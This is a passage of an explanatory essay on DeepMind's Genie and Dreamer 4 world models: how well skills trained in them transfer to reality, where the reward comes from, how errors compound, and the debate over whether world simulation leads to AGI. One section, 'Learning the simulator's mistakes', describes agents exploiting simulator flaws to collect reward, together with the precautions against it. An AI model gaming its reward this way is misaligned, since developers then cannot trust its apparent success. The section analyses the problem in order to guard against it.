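Dreamer 4, another DeepMind agent, uses a world model other than Genie, but it provides the missing comparison with a real environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried to train an agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without letting it practise in the game. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, because the player must first gather wood and stone and make a series of better tools.

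The researchers first trained a world model with two billion parameters to predict video, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play that included the players' actions. They then taught the same network to imitate the players and to predict when a task was complete. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generated, without the agent interacting with the real game during this stage.

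Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes in real, randomly generated Minecraft worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that learned by imitation alone, starting from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's final stage of training, practice inside the world model, raised its success rates and helped it reach each milestone faster, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

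That before-and-after comparison makes this good evidence of transfer, meaning that a skill learned in simulation works elsewhere. But it covers only one game, and the world model had learned from recordings of that game. People also supplied the plan, using a fixed sequence of prompts to tell the agent which item to pursue next. The 0.7% is impressive for an agent that had never practised in the game, but the full task remains mostly unsolved.

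Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. They could not include Genie 3 because it offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button. The team, itself part of DeepMind, also argues that models such as Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of handling objects, which limits their usefulness for training.

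One finding is more encouraging for a general model. Trained on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, Dreamer 4 predicted real frames almost as well as it did with the full set of actions. On a pixel-based measure, it kept 85% of the improvement that the full set brings. A model might therefore learn most of a world from unlabelled video and need only a modest sample of labelled play to become controllable.

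### Planning by trying things out

A simulator used for planning has to be right about the agent's current situation, not just about situations in general. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) demonstrated something close to this kind of planning with Argon, a Gemini 4 model, and Gemini Omni, the video model on which Genie 4 builds. Argon had to arrange five Scrabble tiles to spell its name. It wrote a timed description of one small hand movement, Omni generated the video, and Argon inspected the frames before writing the next description. The finished sequence took 33 steps.

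Google has tried a similar division of work with Genie 4, in which Argon broke a robot task into steps and Genie simulated them. In both cases, a convincing video is only part of a plan. A robot needs joint movements and grip forces rather than the sentences Omni received, and a video of a hand sliding a tile doesn't establish that a real hand could do it.

In another example from Rao, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to put drink cans in a pedal bin. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. Spot then pressed the real pedal and dropped a can inside. This was a demonstration, with no success rate reported. MuJoCo calculates forces and contacts from explicit rules instead of generating video, which is a considerable advantage when a robot might fall over.

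### Where the reward comes from

A generated world produces only images, unlike a video game, which can also signal events such as the player picking up a diamond. Determining whether an agent has succeeded in a generated world therefore requires a separate method.

Hafner and colleagues used events logged in the Minecraft recordings to train a network that predicts reward. This works well for a game that logs events, but a newly generated Genie world has no such log. The Veo study relied on human judges, who can assess any task but are too slow for millions of attempts. Its team proposes replacing them with models that understand both images and text, as the SIMA Team has done with Gemini.

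Of these options, only a general scorer could keep up with an unlimited supply of worlds, but its scores can be wrong. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. That agreement may weaken as the agent improves and behaves in ways unlike anything in those recordings. Regular human checks on new recordings would help, as would tasks in real games where the software can confirm the outcome.

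### Small errors over many steps

A simple calculation shows how quickly a world model's errors can spoil a long run. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so almost two runs in three go wrong. At 24 frames a second, 100 frames last about four seconds. For nine runs in ten to succeed, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step. If instead each step enlarges an existing error by 1%, the error after 100 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 times its original size.

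Real errors are less regular than this. A flickering leaf doesn't hinder an agent looking for a door, and a model may recover if earlier frames still show the correct scene. But the arithmetic shows why a world that looks excellent for a few seconds can be a poor place to practise a long task.

Dreamer 4's network predicts the clean frame directly, because the usual diffusion target leaves subtle errors that build up as the video continues. This change improved the Fréchet video distance of 20-second videos from 124 to 57. The system also adds a little noise to past frames so the model learns not to depend on every detail of its own output.

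Another remedy is to imagine less. Dreamer 4 learns to estimate the future reward from any point, and uses that estimate in place of the steps it doesn't simulate. The target at step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the estimate of future reward, and γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards. The term cₜ is zero if the episode has ended and one otherwise, while λ sets how much to rely on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the estimate. At the final imagined step, the estimate stands in for all later rewards, so the agent can learn from a short sequence about a reward that lies beyond it. However, errors in the estimate then also affect what the agent learns.

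### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent in training can learn to exploit the simulator's faults, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did. Modern video models also have faults, such as in one Veo clip where a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. A policy trained with a reward for holding objects could learn to cause this error, whereas an already trained policy would only encounter it by accident. Good results from testing policies in a simulator therefore do not show that it is safe to train them there.

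Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to their model. Dreamer 4 instead penalises the policy for moving too far from the one that imitates human players, which keeps it near situations covered by the world model's training data. Hafner and colleagues also trained the video predictions on ordinary play, not on a selection rich in successes, because a model trained mostly on successes might predict success for every attempt. They hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the world, so only the agent's actions could affect what happened next.

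The scores in real Minecraft suggest that these precautions worked, because an agent that relied on the model's mistakes would have failed there. The precautions are harder to apply in Genie. Nobody has recorded people playing in a world Genie has just generated, so the penalty would have to compare the agent's actions with behaviour learned in other games. Starting from such behaviour, as SIMA 2 does, may offer some protection, but it also limits how far the agent can depart from what people do.

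### Transfer outside Genie

The decisive test would be to train an agent in Genie and then measure whether it improved in a real game or on a physical robot. Neither DeepMind's published SIMA experiments nor Waymo's account of its simulator includes such a result. SIMA 2 trained in one kind of Genie world and improved in another. The first Genie's imitation experiment tested an agent in a real game, but that agent had not practiced in a generated world.

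DeepMind already has most of what such a test needs. It could take two copies of SIMA 2, give one extra practice in Genie 3 and the other the same amount of practice in ordinary games, and compare them in ASKA, where software can check many of the outcomes. A third copy with no extra practice would show whether Genie helped at all. Navigation tasks would be the fairest to start with because Genie 3's controls are limited. A gain on those tasks would establish transfer only for navigation. Testing crafting, fighting and handling objects would require a Genie model that lets the agent do those things.

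## DeepMind's argument that world simulation leads to AGI, and its critics

DeepMind's December 2024 announcement of Genie 2 linked the model to AGI, although the company had not yet reported training any agent in a Genie world. Parker-Holder and colleagues called Genie 2 "the path to solving a structural problem of training embodied agents safely" while giving them the breadth that AGI requires. Embodied agents, which act through a robot or a character in a simulated world, need wide experience, but rich and varied training environments are scarce. Parker-Holder told Google's *Ask a Techspert* that letting agents learn in the real world instead would be dangerous and costly.

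When DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents could train in an unlimited curriculum of simulated environments. Fruchter told TechCrunch, in a passage reprinted in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, that Genie 3 would matter most for training agents to do general-purpose tasks, which he considered essential to AGI. Parker-Holder told journalists that he wanted a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Parker-Holder hopes that agents in simulated worlds will likewise find solutions that no person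 has shown them.

DeepMind has since repeated the claim. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (January 2026) wrote in *Project Genie* that building AGI requires systems that can handle the diversity of the real world. The Genie 4 announcement that October, quoted in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, used that phrase for the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments. It added that training and testing agents in more lifelike worlds would bring the agents closer to use in the physical world.

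"The path" suggests that there is no other route. That is a stronger claim than "a key stepping stone", which means only that world models are an important help. Neither phrase implies that simulation is enough by itself. The team also described its progress modestly, telling heise online in May 2026 that "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021", the year before ChatGPT was released.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, puts more weight on understanding, and has argued that an AGI must understand the physical world as well as language. Google advertised his podcast interview about Genie 3 as a discussion of how world models help AI understand reality. Tejas Kulkarni, also of DeepMind, expects hybrids of Gemini and Genie that would combine reasoning in language with simulation. Genie 4 already works alongside Gemini models, but they remain separate systems.

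### The argument's premises

DeepMind's statements leave some steps of the argument unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. An agent becomes general by learning from widely varied experience.
2. Reality and hand-built simulations supply too little of that experience.
3. Generated worlds can supply it.
4. What an agent learns in a generated world transfers to reality.

Few researchers would dispute that varied experience helps, and DeepMind has evidence for this. Its AdA agent trained in XLand2, a 3D environment with 25 billion possible tasks, and gradually learned to handle a wider range of tasks it had not seen.

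The claim that environments are scarce is weaker than it was in 2024, because AI models can now build conventional simulations too. Gemini 4 Argon built a copy of a pedal bin in a physics simulator before controlling a robot that used the real one. If language models can write varied simulators in code, agents could get many more environments with exact rules, without a video model.

Generated worlds can provide training footage for robots as well as places to practise. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a DeepMind project in which Argon expands a short request, such as a robot arm soldering two car parts together, into dozens of detailed prompts for Genie 4. Developers could then train robots on the resulting footage. This might make demonstrations much cheaper, but a robot that copies them is unlikely to find an unexpected solution like AlphaGo's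 Move 37, because the video model has already determined how the task is done.

The premise that skills learned in a world model transfer outside it has the least direct evidence. Dreamer 4 learned skills in a world model and used them in the actual Minecraft game, but DeepMind has not published a comparable result for Genie.

### Unlimited worlds and open-ended learning

An unlimited supply of worlds would not help for long if the agent stopped learning from them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a DeepMind paper that Parker-Holder co-wrote, define what it would take for a system to keep producing things worth learning from. They imagine an observer who studies a system's first t products and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The observer's expected error is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that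 observer if it meets two conditions:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that however much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come. Learnability means that studying more of the past makes any given future product easier to predict. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

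AlphaGo meets both conditions for human players, who can learn from its games and still lose to its later versions, but it only plays Go. AdA handles a wider range of tasks, but its novelty levels off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on both the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network, so more worlds would remove only the first limit.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence", a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because, by definition, it can do a wide range of things that no human can match. It argues that training on ever-larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this ability, and that a system would have to develop its own explanations, test them against some source of evidence, and choose what to learn from next.

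This supports DeepMind's interest in endless environments but also shows why Genie is not enough. If Genie produced worlds at random from a fixed distribution, the expected error at any given t would be the same for every future world, so the novelty condition would fail. Something else has to choose worlds that become harder as the agent improves. SIMA 2's training, in which Gemini sets the tasks, is a small step towards this.

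Generated worlds are also a weaker source of evidence than Go. AlphaGo practised under the exact rules of the game, so a surprising move that won in training would also win in a real match. Genie's rules are approximations learned from video. If an agent finds a surprising way to move a heavy object in Genie, the method might work in reality, or it might depend on an error in how Genie simulates weight.

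### A model inside the agent

Hassabis's emphasis on understanding is easy to confuse with the case for training in Genie, because both use the term "world model". A general agent could need an internal model of its environment without needing to train in an environment that a model generates. People, for example, have internal models of the world without having grown up in a simulator.

Some researchers have doubted that agents need even an internal model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without an internal representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), another DeepMind paper, proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent must have an internal model.

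The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent can see the whole current state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

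The agent may fall short of the best possible policy by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof needs only a small set of them.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate of it, P̂, from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

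|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model of its environment.

The proof offers the agent a series of choices. For example, a sticky door might open with probability P at each push. A researcher tells the agent to make the door open either at most r times in 100 pushes or more than r times. The researcher designs the goal so that the agent's action shows which option it is pursuing.

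"More than r" is the better choice when r is low, and "at most r" when r is high. The researcher raises r one step at a time and notes where the agent switches. An optimal agent switches around the median number of openings, so a switch near 70 means P is about 0.7. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model without anyone examining the agent's network.

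Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that considers only the next step does not need to contain a world model.

Within its assumptions, the theorem strongly supports the claim about internal models, but it gives no reason to prefer training in generated worlds, because it holds however the agent was trained. The agents in the experiment learned from random actions recorded in the test environment itself, rather than a generated world, and they still contained world models.

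The theorem also covers new goals in one unchanging environment, whereas DeepMind wants Genie to prepare agents for unfamiliar places. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for 101-step goals with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about the rare events developers hope to simulate, such as a tornado or a child running into the road.

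The result suggests a danger in training agents with Genie. An agent that masters long tasks in a simulated world will learn a model of that world, including the ways it differs from the real one. Genie's worlds do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because the agent sees only part of them at a time, but the same reasoning makes Genie's accuracy important.

### Looking real and behaving correctly

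Eric Hal Schwartz also raised the question of accuracy in a sceptical opinion piece about Genie 4 for TechRadar. He complained that Google cannot announce an impressive model without bringing in AGI. According to the headline, creating convincing fake worlds does not mean AI understands the real one. DeepMind's stepping-stone argument is about what agents learn, so Genie itself need not understand anything in a human sense. But its worlds must behave enough like reality for what the agents learn to be useful.

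*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws by training them on simple animations of moving and colliding shapes, whose exact laws were known. The models predicted motion almost perfectly in situations like those in training but failed outside that range. For example, a model trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slow down or speed up to match the training examples. It imitated similar cases instead of learning the rule that a freely moving ball keeps its speed.

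The same study also partly supports DeepMind's argument. When the researchers increased the variety of object combinations in training from 6 templates to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. A model trained on enough varied video may therefore be reliable in most ordinary situations without having learned general laws. That reliability may not extend to a Move 37, which would probably take the agent outside ordinary situations.

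*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares video models' predictions with footage of real experiments. The team filmed 66 scenarios, involving for example falling objects, liquids and magnets, and asked video models to continue each clip. Because repeated experiments differ slightly, they filmed each scenario twice and defined 100% as the level of agreement between the two recordings. The best model scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but had the lowest physics score.

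Neither study included Genie, and both tested models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate Genie 4 is. The gap between appearance and physics still matters because DeepMind's public evidence for Genie is mostly recordings. Viewers easily notice a blurred face but may miss a ball that rolls slightly too far, and a robot that practises with that ball could learn to throw it badly.

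TechTalks reports a related objection from Philip, the presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who asked how agents could be fully reliable if they trained in worlds with faulty physics. The Genie team replied that success in simulation can't guarantee success in reality, but failure in simulation can reveal that an agent is unreliable. That answer supports testing agents in Genie but doesn't justify training them there. A better defense of training would be that developers can correct an agent's remaining errors with a small amount of real-world practice, as they do with conventional simulators, but DeepMind has yet to demonstrate this with Genie.

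### Pixels or abstract predictions

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, agrees that AI needs world models but thinks generating pixels is the wrong way to build them. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact pattern of ripples on a pond. A model that must generate every ripple uses much of its capacity on details that will not affect any decision. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each image into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation. In training, it can learn to leave out the ripples and keep the position of a boat.

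*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, tested the idea on robots. The researchers pretrained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot data to predict the effects of actions. Using the model, robot arms could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. To choose an action, the system compared the predicted results of many candidates with a picture of the goal. This took about 16 seconds per action, while a similar method using Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took four minutes.

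That is strong evidence for abstract prediction when a robot needs to plan. But Genie's main purpose is to provide an environment for separate agents that observe the world through images. Any agent that can use a screen can practise in Genie, whereas JEPA's predictions are useful only to an agent built to read its representation. People can also watch a generated video and notice errors. Dreamer 4 weakens LeCun's case too, since it improved at real Minecraft by practising inside a model trained to reconstruct video.

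An AGI could plan with an abstract model and practice in a generator like Genie. LeCun's argument is therefore a stronger objection to using Genie as an agent's internal model than to using it to train agents.

### Stored geometry

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet dataset and co-founded World Labs, shares DeepMind's view that AI must go beyond language. In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she called spatial intelligence the next frontier for AI and wrote that generated worlds must be consistent in their geometry and physics. World Labs' first product, Marble, creates lasting 3D scenes that users can export, whereas Genie keeps only recent frames.

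Stored geometry is better for some kinds of training, such as teaching a robot to tidy a house, where the cupboards must stay in the same place. It also lets a developer rerun exactly the same scene with a different agent. The more dynamic worlds that Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit to frame-by-frame generation matter more for simulating weather and crowds than for simulating fixed objects.

World Labs' research suggests that developers may not have to choose between the approaches. Its Real-Time Frame Model, released in 2025, generates images without building an explicit 3D scene but records the viewing position and direction of each earlier frame. When the user returns to a place, the model can retrieve frames from nearby instead of relying on the most recent ones. Adding a similar mechanism to Genie could address much of Li's objection while keeping frame-by-frame generation. The 2026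 purchases and bids for World Labs and Decart, the company behind the Minecraft model Oasis, show commercial demand for world models but do not test the claim that world simulation leads to AGI.

### Reaching AGI without simulated worlds

The most basic challenge to DeepMind's argument is that AGI may not need 3D worlds. Agents built on language models already write software, use computers and do advanced mathematics, mostly without training in anything like Genie. The environments they learn from are often programs that run or fail and proofs that a computer can check. These cost less to run than generated video and give much more reliable feedback.

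This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem. A language-model agent that can complete long tasks on a computer may well contain a model of how that computer behaves, which it could have learned from text and real use. Hughes and colleagues' case for open-ended learning does not require images either, because mathematics and programming offer an endless supply of harder problems and ways to check the answers.

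DeepMind can reply that ability with language does not automatically carry over to acting in space. The Gemini model inside SIMA 2, for example, failed at nearly all of its tasks before its game training. Robots face a harder version of this problem. Parker-Holder told heise online that they must first learn to grasp any object and walk on any surface reliably, and then develop social intelligence, the ability to cope with unpredictable human behaviour. He sees the greatest potential for world models in this second step.

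This would be valuable because a clumsy robot cannot safely learn about people by practising on them. But Genie 3 struggled to model several independent agents, and although the Genie 4 team said its "most dramatic leap" was in simulating people, according to Deutscher, natural movement is not the same as a realistic response to a robot blocking the corridor.

How much world simulation matters for AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. If it means human-level ability at most cognitive tasks, an agent working entirely through a computer might qualify without being able to cook a meal. If the definition includes physical work, agents will need to learn about space, force and other people, but they could get some of that experience from conventional simulators and real robots. Language models could also help design the training. Genie would be necessary, and not just useful, only if agents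 could not learn some important skills well enough from these other sources.
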